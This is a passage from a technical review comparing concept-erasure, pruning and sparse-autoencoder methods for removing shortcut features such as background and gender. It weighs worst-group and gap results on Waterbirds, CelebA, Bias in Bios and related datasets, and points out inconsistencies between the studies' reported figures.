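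More training data reduces the effect because fewer directions remain unseen. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label 50,000 additional CelebA images, then trained a model without the shortcut on both these predictions and the true labels. This raised its average accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% and left accuracy on the earrings-only group almost unchanged, at 58.7%.

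The same problem can arise after erasure or pruning if the new head has more weights than training examples. Refitting on balanced groups makes this more likely because balancing usually discards most of the data, as in deep feature reweighting. Accuracy could then fall because the sample is small, even if the edit removed only the background. Fitting the head on a larger balanced set would help show whether the small sample or the edit caused the loss.

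## What do results on Waterbirds and CelebA show?

Most scores below come from studies already described. The newest come from *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026), which tested seven erasure methods on Waterbirds and three text datasets, with and without a preparatory step it introduces, called disentangling. Deep feature reweighting, by Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains the last layer on group-balanced data without removing anything, so it shows what retraining alone can achieve.

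Each result is worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. All the networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the network further on the benchmark, and "frozen" means they did not.

| Study | Method | Network | Labels used | Head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstege and colleagues | no removal | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | task | – | 72.4 / 86.7 | 55.3 / 78.9 |
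| | INLP | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 71.8 / 82.0 | 57.4 / 73.0 |
| | RLACE | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 57.4 / 77.5 | 57.2 / 73.4 |
| | LEACE | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 61.1 / 78.5 | 59.6 / 73.5 |
| | JSE | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 87.8 / 90.4 | 74.4 / 84.9 |
| Pont and Garth | no removal | ResNet-50, frozen | task | fitted | 56.5 / – | – |
| | LEACE | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 13.7 / – | – |
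| | disentangling, then LEACE | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 74.5 / – | – |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | best 100 units kept | ResNet-50, frozen | task, bird masks | refitted | 67.7 / – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | no removal | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | task | – | 72.6 / 97.3 | 47.2 / 95.6 |
| | NeuronTune, refit on training images | same | task | refitted | 92.2 / 94.4 | 83.1 / 92.0 |
| | NeuronTune, refit on validation images | same | task | refitted | 92.5 / 94.5 | 87.3 / 90.3 |
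| | last-layer retraining | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 92.4 / 94.9 | 87.0 / 92.6 |
| Le and colleagues | no removal | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | task | – | 74.9 / 91.5 | 49.7 / 90.1 |
| | PruSC | same | task | fine-tuned with encoder | 82.5 / 89.4 | 89.7 / 91.0 |
| | last-layer retraining | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 91.5 / 93.7 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| Hakemi and colleagues | no removal | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | task | – | 75.3 / 99.7 | 48.8 / 95.9 |
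| | single-weight editing | same | shortcut; group accuracies | edited, otherwise frozen | 93.2 / 95.1 | 84.9 / 90.3 |
| | last-layer retraining | same | task, shortcut | refitted | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

### Which scores can be compared

Scores are safest to compare within a study. Across studies, gains over the untreated network are better to compare, and only where the untreated networks score similarly. On Waterbirds, the untreated fine-tuned networks score between 72.4% and 75.3%. The 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 is now a historical baseline, and using it instead would make a method's gain look 12 to 15 points larger.

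Average accuracies can't be compared across studies. Holstege and colleagues used test sets with no correlation between task and shortcut, which lowers the average of a classifier that relies on the shortcut. Each average for Hakemi and colleagues is the worst-group score plus the gap they report.

Some baselines may also be copies of published numbers. Le and colleagues say they ran last-layer retraining on their own network, but their CelebA result, 88.3 ± 1.1, is identical to the published result Hakemi and colleagues list. Copying can also introduce errors. Hakemi and colleagues give 88.0% as the worst-group accuracy on CelebA of JTT, a method that retrains a network with more weight on its mistakes, while Zheng and colleagues give 88.0% as JTT's average accuracy and 81.1% as its worst-group accuracy.

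### Erasure as the correlation grows

Holstege and colleagues varied how often the task and shortcut labels agreed in training, from 50% (no correlation) to 90%. They reduced each representation to 300 principal components, applied the eraser and fitted a new head. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

| Dataset | Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
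| Waterbirds | no removal | 87.3 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 72.4 |
| Waterbirds | INLP | 87.4 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | RLACE | 87.5 | 86.0 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Waterbirds | LEACE | 87.6 | 86.2 | 81.0 | 73.7 | 61.1 |
| Waterbirds | JSE | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| CelebA | no removal | 81.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| CelebA | INLP | 81.3 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.7 | 57.4 |
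| CelebA | RLACE | 82.0 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 57.2 |
| CelebA | LEACE | 82.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 65.8 | 59.6 |
| CelebA | JSE | 80.9 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 |

With a weak correlation, every eraser helps a little. With a strong one, INLP does no better than the untreated network on Waterbirds, and RLACE and LEACE do much worse. On CelebA with a 90% correlation, all three have slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the untreated network. Without removal, accuracy is 55% and 69% on the rare combinations of hair colour and gender, and above 95% on the common ones. LEACE raises accuracy on the rare combinations to about 86% but lowers it on the common ones to 60% and 63%. Worst-group accuracy rises by four points, but the worst group is now one of the common combinations, and average accuracy falls by more than five points.

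This fall is about as large as the theory of guardedness predicts. If the labels agree in 90% of examples for each value of the shortcut, β is 0.8, and guardedness leaves a fifth of the original signal in the common groups. With uncorrelated labels, LEACE averaged 86% on CelebA, which corresponds to a signal of about 1.08 standard deviations if the noise is normally distributed. A fifth of that is 0.22, which gives an accuracy of 59%, compared with the observed 60% and 63%. The theory also predicts 97% for the rare groups, but they stayed near 86%. This may be because a network fine-tuned on skewed data learns poorer features for the task.

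The original CelebA is much less skewed than this. Its correlation (β = −0.22) is about as strong as in the 60% column, where erasure did no harm. But only 0.9% of its training images show blond men, and untreated networks score 50% or less on its worst group, compared with 80% in that column. So we can't tell from the resampled experiment how well LEACE would repair an ordinary CelebA classifier. Waterbirds, with a β of 0.84, is slightly more skewed than the 90% column.

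JSE, which estimates the task and shortcut directions together, stays within about a point of 88% on Waterbirds at every correlation. On CelebA it loses about six points. At 90% correlation, its worst group there is one of the rare combinations, as it is without removal, which suggests that JSE leaves some of the shortcut in place. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the method becomes more sensitive to sampling error as the correlation grows.

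Applying the erasers directly to pixels makes the removed information visible. This was done with CelebA images shrunk to 50 by 50 greyscale pixels. The task was to detect glasses, smiling was the shortcut, and the two labels agreed in 80% of examples. JSE mainly changed the area around the mouth, while the other methods also changed the glasses.

All these erasers were fitted to the skewed data, so their poor scores are weak evidence of how well TC-LEACE, or LEACE fitted on group-balanced data, would perform. In principle, both avoid the reversal.

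### Disentangling before erasure

Pont and Garth try to separate task and shortcut before erasing anything. They first give each property a score m, which is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of a fitted probe. A property that no probe can read has a score of zero. They then measure how much two properties overlap by erasing one with LEACE and checking how much of the other's score disappears:

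r(Z→Y) = 1 − m_Y after erasing Z / m_Y before

They combine this with the same quantity in the other direction, for instance by averaging the two, and multiply the result by the smaller of the two scores. Suppose the bird's score is 0.5 and the background's is 0.6. If erasing the background reduces the bird's score to 0.2, r is 0.6. If erasing the bird reduces the background's score to 0.36, r is 0.4. The average is 0.5 and the smaller score is also 0.5, so the overlap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

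The name "topological" comes from treating the scores as the heights of peaks and the overlaps as the saddles between them. A persistence diagram, a standard tool in topology, records the height of each peak and the saddle at which it joins a higher one. The diagram is useful for finding the overlaps that hold the groups together when there are many properties, but with one task and one shortcut it contains little more than the two scores and their overlap.

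Pont and Garth edit a representation by choosing a target diagram and training a transformation of X to match it, refitting the probes during training. The transformation can disentangle the task from the shortcut by lowering the saddle between them, and an existing eraser then removes the shortcut. The transformation can also erase the shortcut directly, by aiming for a shortcut score of zero while preserving the task's score.

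They tested both versions on ResNet-50 features for Waterbirds and on BERT representations for three text datasets: Bias in Bios, a set of tweets and the Jigsaw set of online comments. They reduced all the representations to 128 dimensions and did not fine-tune the networks. To make the methods comparable, they required a linear probe to retain less than 10% leakage on a scale adjusted for chance. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs, include these:

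| Method | Waterbirds | Bias in Bios | Tweets | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no removal (no leakage limit) | 56.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 53.3 |
| INLP | 27.9 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| RLACE | 14.6 | 59.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| Obliviator | 18.7 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 52.6 |
| disentangling, then LEACE | 74.5 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| disentangling, then Obliviator | 69.3 | 83.5 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
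| direct topological erasure | 71.2 | 86.5 | 55.7 | 57.4 |

Disentangling raised the scores of all seven erasers on all four datasets, by 21.9 points on average. Much of this came from Waterbirds, where the average gain was 53.9 points. Results were less stable with some erasers. For example, disentangling followed by INLP scored 66.0% on Waterbirds, with a spread of 8.8 points between runs.

LEACE and SPLINCE have identical scores of 14% on Waterbirds, as the theorem about erasers with the same kernel predicts for a refitted head. These scores are far below the 61% that Holstege and colleagues found for LEACE. The frozen features here are weaker, and the correlation is probably stronger. Guardedness then leaves almost no signal in the common groups, and since 77% of the training images show landbirds, the head would tend to classify every image as a landbird.

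It is less clear why disentangling works. Applying LEACE before or after an invertible linear map gives equivalent results, so such a map could not change the predictions of an unregularised, refitted head. The transformation must therefore be nonlinear, discard some directions or come from differently weighted data. The framework allows nonlinear transformations, which can let a linear head use information it could not use before, so some of the gain may come from better task features instead of cleaner removal. Training the same kind of transformation on the task alone would help separate these two effects.

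The advantage also depends on how strict the leakage limit is. On Waterbirds, direct topological erasure kept 71.2% at a leakage of 4.3%, compared with 27.9% for INLP at 6.9%. When Pont and Garth relaxed the limit, several standard erasers recovered much of their accuracy and the gap narrowed.

### NeuronTune and the validation images

NeuronTune reaches the same worst-group accuracy as last-layer retraining on both datasets, without using group labels. To find out how much of this comes from deleting units, we can look at what the same refit achieves with every unit left in place. Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison:

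| Images for choosing units | Images for refitting | Units deleted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | training | no | 82.7 | 53.9 |
| training | training | yes | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| validation | training | yes | 92.2 | 83.1 |
| half of validation | half of validation | yes | 92.5 | 87.3 |

Deleting units raises the score by 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA when the units are chosen using the validation images. When they are chosen using the training images, deletion lowers the score by 4.7 points on Waterbirds and raises it by only 4.6 on CelebA.

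The Waterbirds validation images have balanced backgrounds, which also helps any method that uses them. Le and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 92.6% for refitting a head on a class-balanced sample of these images, without removing anything. NeuronTune reaches 92.5%, so its Waterbirds score doesn't show that deleting units improves on a refit with the same kind of data.

The CelebA result is better evidence for pruning because the validation images are skewed. When Zheng and colleagues refitted the head on half of them without suppressing any units, worst-group accuracy was 73.0%. Deleting the selected units raised it to 87.3% and lowered average accuracy from 93.9% to 90.3%. Last-layer retraining reaches 87.0% worst-group accuracy with a higher average, 92.6%, but requires gender labels for the images it uses. Deleting units can apparently substitute for those labels on CelebA.

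### PruSC and the pruning ratio

PruSC, which removes individual weights throughout the network, has the highest CelebA score in the first table, at 89.7%. When Le and colleagues refitted only the head on PruSC's small dataset, they got 67.7% on CelebA and 75.5% on Waterbirds, which are 22 and 7 points lower than PruSC's scores. On Waterbirds, PruSC scores well below last-layer retraining, partly because it doesn't use the balanced validation images.

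A second experiment on CelebA, with the smaller network ResNet-18, separates the ingredients:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| head refitted, nothing pruned | 79.5% |
| whole network fine-tuned, nothing pruned | 78.9% |
| pruned without the contrastive loss, then fine-tuned | 41.8% |
| pruned with the contrastive loss, not fine-tuned | 43.7% |
| pruned with the contrastive loss, then fine-tuned (PruSC) | 89.6% |

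PruSC beats fine-tuning the whole unpruned network by 10.7 points. The gain doesn't come from making the network smaller, since pruning without the contrastive loss did far worse than just refitting the head.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how much is pruned. On CelebA, it was highest when PruSC removed about 40% to 50% of the weights. Average accuracy changed little up to 70%, so choosing a pruning ratio by average accuracy alone could easily lead to poor worst-group accuracy. Beyond 70%, both measures collapsed.

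PruSC doesn't target a particular shortcut, and Le and colleagues tested whether it helps with several at once by measuring minority-group accuracy for six CelebA attributes. For beards, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 92.1%, compared with 78.0% for last-layer retraining on data balanced by gender. But when they grouped the images by hair colour and age, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%, even though their text describes an improvement for every attribute.

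### Editing a single weight too far

Hakemi and colleagues' single-weight editing reached 93.2% on Waterbirds and 84.9% on CelebA. They list 92.9% and 88.3% for last-layer retraining. They classify their method as needing no group annotations, but setting its strength requires group accuracies, so last-layer retraining is the fair comparison.

The single-weight edit worked best at 13% of its full strength on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA. At higher strengths, worst-group accuracy fell again because a different group became the worst. LEACE has a similar effect on skewed data, but its strength is fixed, while the single-weight edit can be tuned to the point where the groups are most equal.

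Erasure could also have such a setting. As we subtract a larger fraction of what LEACE would subtract, the background's influence on the original head changes gradually from positive to negative, so it would be close to zero at some fraction. The head would have to stay frozen, because refitting can undo a partial edit, as it did with NeuronTune.

### Comparing projection with pruning

The studies by Holstege and colleagues, Pont and Garth, Zheng and colleagues, Le and colleagues, and Hakemi and colleagues do not test a standard projection method against the deletion of whole units in their main comparisons. Any ranking of the two families of methods must therefore rely on scores from different experiments.

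The closest comparison of the two methods uses frozen ResNet-50 features on Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points by keeping only the 100 units most tied to the bird, while Pont and Garth found that LEACE lowered it by 42.8 points. The gap is too large for details of the setup to explain, but the methods had different goals. LEACE had to meet a strict limit on what a linear probe could read, which the pruned representation would probably have failed. Darbinyan and colleagues also tried a learned change of basis on the same features, and it did better than their pruning. That favours directions over units, although the change of basis used shortcut labels and balanced groups and the pruning did not.

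Whether NeuronTune or JSE does better on Waterbirds depends on which data and labels are available. With fine-tuned networks, NeuronTune reached 92.2% when it chose its units on balanced validation images, compared with 87.8% for JSE. The networks were almost equally accurate before either method was applied. With training images alone, NeuronTune reached 78.0%, about ten points below JSE, which had shortcut labels and a slightly weaker correlation.

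These scores support the narrower conclusion that enforcing linear guardedness on the skewed data is a poor way to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the task. They can't show whether pruning would beat JSE, or LEACE fitted on balanced groups, if each method used the same network, images and labels.

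## What do results on biased text classification show?

Most tests on text use Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Erasure does far less damage here than on Waterbirds, but gender gaps often remain afterward.

### INLP and LEACE on the biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on three representations of the biographies. Bag-of-words counts how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. The FastText representation adds up pretrained vectors for the words. The third is the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special marker representing the whole text. They didn't fine-tune FastText or BERT, and they measured the results on 98,344 held-out biographies. Belrose and colleagues later ran a similar test on BERT with *LEACE*. The gaps in the table are root mean squares over the 28 occupations:

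| Method | Representation | Head | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | bag-of-words | refitted | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| INLP | FastText | refitted | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| INLP | BERT | refitted | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | BERT | frozen | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE | BERT | refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

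INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. The drop may depend on how much of the representation INLP removes. INLP used 150 probes on FastText vectors, which usually have 300 units, and 300 probes on BERT vectors, which have 768. It used 100 probes on bag-of-words, which has one unit for every word in the vocabulary, and accuracy rose.

LEACE removes only one dimension, and it lowered accuracy by two points or less. With what was presumably the original head, the gap fell by 58%. Belrose and colleagues describe this head as fitted on the projected vectors, but they then report refitting it as a separate step. Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid most of the reduction, leaving the gap only 20% below where it started.

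INLP's figures come from refitted heads, so the fairer comparison on BERT is with LEACE's last row. INLP reduced the gap to 0.095 and lost 5.7 points of accuracy, while LEACE reduced it to 0.158 and lost 1.2. The number of dimensions removed may not fully explain this difference, because INLP trained each probe within a single occupation, whereas LEACE equalised the means for men and women over the whole dataset. TC-LEACE, which erases within each task class, would remove at most 28 dimensions for 28 occupations, so testing it here would help separate the two explanations.

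INLP's 0.095 on BERT is a single figure for 28 occupations, so it could mean a gap of about 0.1 in every occupation, or a gap of 0.50 in one and none in the other 27. Accuracy, by contrast, is barely affected by rare occupations. Professors make up 30% of the biographies and rappers less than half a percent, so a method could fail on most rappers without visibly changing accuracy.

Both studies therefore also measured how closely the gap in each occupation correlates with the occupation's share of women. Before erasure, the classifiers recognised women best in occupations where women are common, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. INLP lowered the correlation to 0.67 for bag-of-words, 0.43 for FastText and 0.47 for BERT, and LEACE with a frozen head lowered it to 0.39. Halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged, so erasure must have changed the pattern of the gaps as well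 as their size. De-Arteaga and colleagues got 0.71 with word vectors after deleting names and pronouns from the text, which is higher than the correlations INLP achieved with those words still in the input.

### Why a gap survives guardedness

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to a form of statistical parity, in which every linear score has the same average for men and women. The TPR gap is the difference in true positive rate between men and women within one occupation, and it can be large even when the averages across all occupations are equal.

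Suppose that nurses make up 9% of the women in a dataset and 1% of the men, and that a linear head gives every biography a "nurse" score. The average scores are:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| nurses | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| everyone else | −0.275 | 0 |
| whole dataset | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Women and men have the same average score overall, as guardedness requires, because nurses are so few that a slightly lower score for the many women in other jobs offsets female nurses' one-point advantage over male nurses. But if scores vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts "nurse" above 1.5, it correctly labels 93% of the female nurses and only 69% of the male ones.

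Erasing gender within each occupation would rule out this example, but a TPR gap could remain. The TPR depends on how many scores fall above the threshold, which can differ between groups with the same mean score. If scores are normally distributed and male and female surgeons both average one point above the threshold, but the standard deviation is 1 for men and 2 for women, the classifier correctly classifies 84% of the men and 69% of the women.

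The same arithmetic helps explain why LEACE reduces accuracy only slightly here. In the nurse example, β is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, compared with 0.84 in Waterbirds. Guardedness therefore removes about 8% of the signal for female nurses, whereas it would remove most of the signal for waterbirds on water. This depends on having many occupations, each a small part of the data. With only two occupations, β can be large.

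Refitting the head probably increases the gap because gender still helps to predict occupation in the training data. A biography that mentions a hospital is more likely to belong to a nurse if its subject is a woman. The original head could get gender from the direction that LEACE removes, so subtler clues were less useful. A new head can't use that direction, but it can use features that differ between men and women in medical jobs, as long as those differences cancel out over the whole dataset. One could test this explanation by refitting the head on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. If it is right, most of the increase should disappear.

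### Tweets with a controlled correlation

In the biographies, the correlation between task and shortcut came from the web data. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran a test in which they set the correlation themselves. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the shortcut was the author's race, which the dataset represents by whether the author speaks African American English or Standard American English. They kept both sentiments and both groups equally common and changed only the share of happy tweets in African American English. The shares for happy and sad tweets added up to 100%, so when 80% of happy tweets were in African American English, 20% of sad tweets were.

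The encoder was DeepMoji, a network trained to predict the emojis in tweets. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on top of it, applied INLP to the hidden layer and refitted the final layer:

| Share among happy tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
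| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy had come from using race to predict sentiment. Accuracy before erasure rises with the correlation, which suggests that the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets, so using race improved the score. A classifier that ignored race should score about 76% in every row, the level it reaches when race and sentiment are unrelated. INLP scores about ten points below that in the last two rows, probably because it also removed information useful for classifying sentiment.

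The hidden layer may partly explain this result. It was trained on the skewed tweets, and at a share of 80% that training would have done little to separate race from sentiment, so removing one would remove much of the other. The biographies don't have this problem because BERT and FastText were not trained on the biased task.

A smaller gap is also less impressive when accuracy falls this far. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap, so some of the drop from 0.45 to 0.15 may come from worse predictions for everyone. Ravfogel and colleagues say that extra rounds of INLP shrink the gap but lower accuracy, so a full comparison would show how accuracy changes with the gap at each correlation.

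### Testing SPLINCE without the correlation

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters used a stricter design to test SPLINCE, the eraser that keeps every unit's covariance with the task label. They varied the correlation in the training data but removed it from the test data. They ran one test on Bias in Bios and another on toxic comments in several languages. Using the shortcut doesn't improve accuracy on such a test set, so losing it can't explain a fall in accuracy.

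The design also disadvantages erasers that enforce guardedness on skewed data. In the three-unit example with a correlation of 0.8, LEACE makes the rare groups much easier to classify, but on a test set with equal groups it lowers average accuracy from about 84% to 74%. SPLINCE allows the same linear predictions as LEACE, so any advantage over LEACE must come from a penalty on large weights, a frozen head or early stopping.

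Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers on Bias in Bios and on WinoBias, a test of whether a model lets stereotypes decide which person a pronoun refers to. The benefit depends on how one fits the head, so a practitioner could first try LEACE with a weaker penalty. If LEACE then performs as well, SPLINCE adds little beyond convenience.

SPLINCE has a clearer use in generative language models, whose output layer normally isn't retrained. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested whether it could remove stereotyped gender and keep factual gender. A model should predict "she" after "the queen said that", because a queen is a woman by definition, but predicting "she" after "the nurse said that" relies on a stereotype. Erasing everything that predicts a pronoun would damage both predictions. SPLINCE can treat the stereotype as the shortcut and factual gender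 as the task, keeping the covariance with factual gender at the size the frozen output layer was trained on.

The theory also predicts that if words with a female stereotype are often factually female too, a guarded score must weight the stereotype in reverse, as it did with the background in the bird example. As a side effect, the model might then predict "he" more often after "nurse" than after "plumber". Reporting results for the two words separately would reveal this, but an average measure of bias might not.

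### Deleting neurons and sparse features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) compared deleting neurons with deleting latents from sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of coordinates that are mostly zero. They reduced Bias in Bios to two occupations, professors and nurses. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and occupation.

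Their classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They call their repair method SHIFT, and it works in four steps:

1. Estimate which latents throughout the model most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training set. This gave 67 latents.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each latent and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including many that promote words associated with women.
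3. Set those latents to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same skewed data.

Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons as well but gave up because almost none of the neurons had a meaning a person could recognise. Instead, they made the choice easier by using the gender labels in the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and fixed each at its mean. They did the same with 55 latents but set those to zero. Both selections use labels that SHIFT doesn't have, so they call them skylines, meaning rough upper limits.

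The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "woman". It measures whether the classifier uses gender, not whether a new probe could detect it, and 50% is ideal. The last two columns give the average accuracy for the pairings seen in training and for the unseen ones. Because the test groups are equally large, these averages equal P + G − 50 and P − G + 50, where P is the occupation accuracy and G the gender accuracy.

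| Edit | Occupation | Gender | Worst group | Seen pairings | Unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| 55 latents, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
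| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Deleting neurons more than doubled accuracy on female professors and male nurses, but accuracy on these groups was still close to guessing. Deleting polysemantic neurons can also remove useful information, but this number of deletions lowered accuracy on the pairings seen in training by only 0.6 points. The main problem here is therefore that too much of the shortcut remains.

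Deleting more neurons might therefore work better, since 55 neurons needn't carry the same amount of information as 55 latents. In a separate experiment on grammar, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 nodes in their sparse network accounted for most of it. Some of those nodes are catch-all terms for whatever the autoencoders miss, which makes them larger than a neuron, but the difference is still large. A fairer test would delete 55, 500 and 1,500 neurons and measure all four groups each time.

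The worst-group score of 62.9% for the 55 latents chosen with gender labels must be wrong if the table's columns describe the same classifier. These latents average 84.2% on the two groups with unseen pairings, so even if one group scored 100%, the other could not score below 68.4%. The seen pairings leave even less room for a low score. The 62.9% figure makes human judgement look 13 points better than selection with labels, although the other columns show almost no difference.

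The extra training in step 4 provides stronger evidence that SHIFT removed most of the usable gender information. Every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier can fit the data equally well using gender or occupation. If gender had still been easy to read, more training could have made the classifier rely on it again. Instead, accuracy on the unseen pairings rose from 84.5% to 91.1%. Refitting after LEACE had the opposite effect on the gender gap, though with a different model and 28 occupations.

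### How hard the professor and nurse test is

Removing gender may be unusually easy in this version of the biographies. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that 10 of the 55 deleted latents came from the embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. Deleting only these 10 gave an occupation accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to SHIFT's full result. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

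Another approach skips the latents and deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the text. With these words removed, a linear classifier on the model's first layer scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% on its worst group, even though it was trained on the fully skewed set. This matches SHIFT with further training. SHIFT did better on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used and where the same deletion gave only 86.5%, but someone who just wants a good classifier can choose the layer.

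De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns left a gap across all 28 occupations. The two results are compatible because nurses and professors do very different work, so their biographies contain plenty of words that tell them apart without reference to gender. Surgeons and physicians would be harder to separate, so small differences in how people write about men and women could matter more. The post criticizes the dataset, and its findings weaken the case that one needs sparse autoencoders to repair this classifier, but they don't show that SHIFT would fail on a harder dataset.

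The comparison between neurons and latents is less vulnerable to this criticism. If a handful of words carry most of the gender information, it should be easy to remove, yet pruning the best 55 neurons left the classifier heavily dependent on it. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers that have a privileged basis from layers that don't, which suggests a partial explanation. Word embeddings don't have one, so there is little reason to expect "she" and "Mrs" to correspond to single neurons, but a sparse autoencoder can learn a direction for each.

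These results don't show how neuron deletion compares with linear erasure, because the experiment has no LEACE or INLP condition. LEACE couldn't work on the experiment's training set, where gender and occupation have identical labels, because making the means equal for men and women would also make them equal for professors and nurses. One could instead fit LEACE on the balanced set, using the same labels that selected the 55 neurons, and then apply it to the same Pythia classifier. The INLP and LEACE results on BERT aren't comparable with these, because they use a different model, 28 occupations and the TPR gap instead of worst-group accuracy.

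### Keeping recognition while reducing bias

Removing all gender information from a text model's representation can also be a mistake. A model may need to know that a name is usually a woman's to choose the right pronoun, but it shouldn't infer her job from it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether deletion can separate recognising gender from making such inferences in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model. They measured how strongly the model linked demographic groups to professions and education levels, and whether it could still recognise the group from a name.

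One study selected sparse autoencoder latents either by how much they contributed to the model's output or by how well their activity correlated with the demographic group. Deleting the latents that contributed most reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without reducing accuracy at recognising names. Selecting by correlation worked better for bias about education. Neither method was best for every bias, so a practitioner would have to test both on the bias they want to remove.

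This outcome does not meet the standard of linear guardedness, because the demographic group is still readable. But it is the right result if the aim is to stop a model from using gender where it shouldn't. Shan and Mueller deleted latents rather than neurons, so their success is weak evidence about whether the same separation is possible with the model's original neurons.
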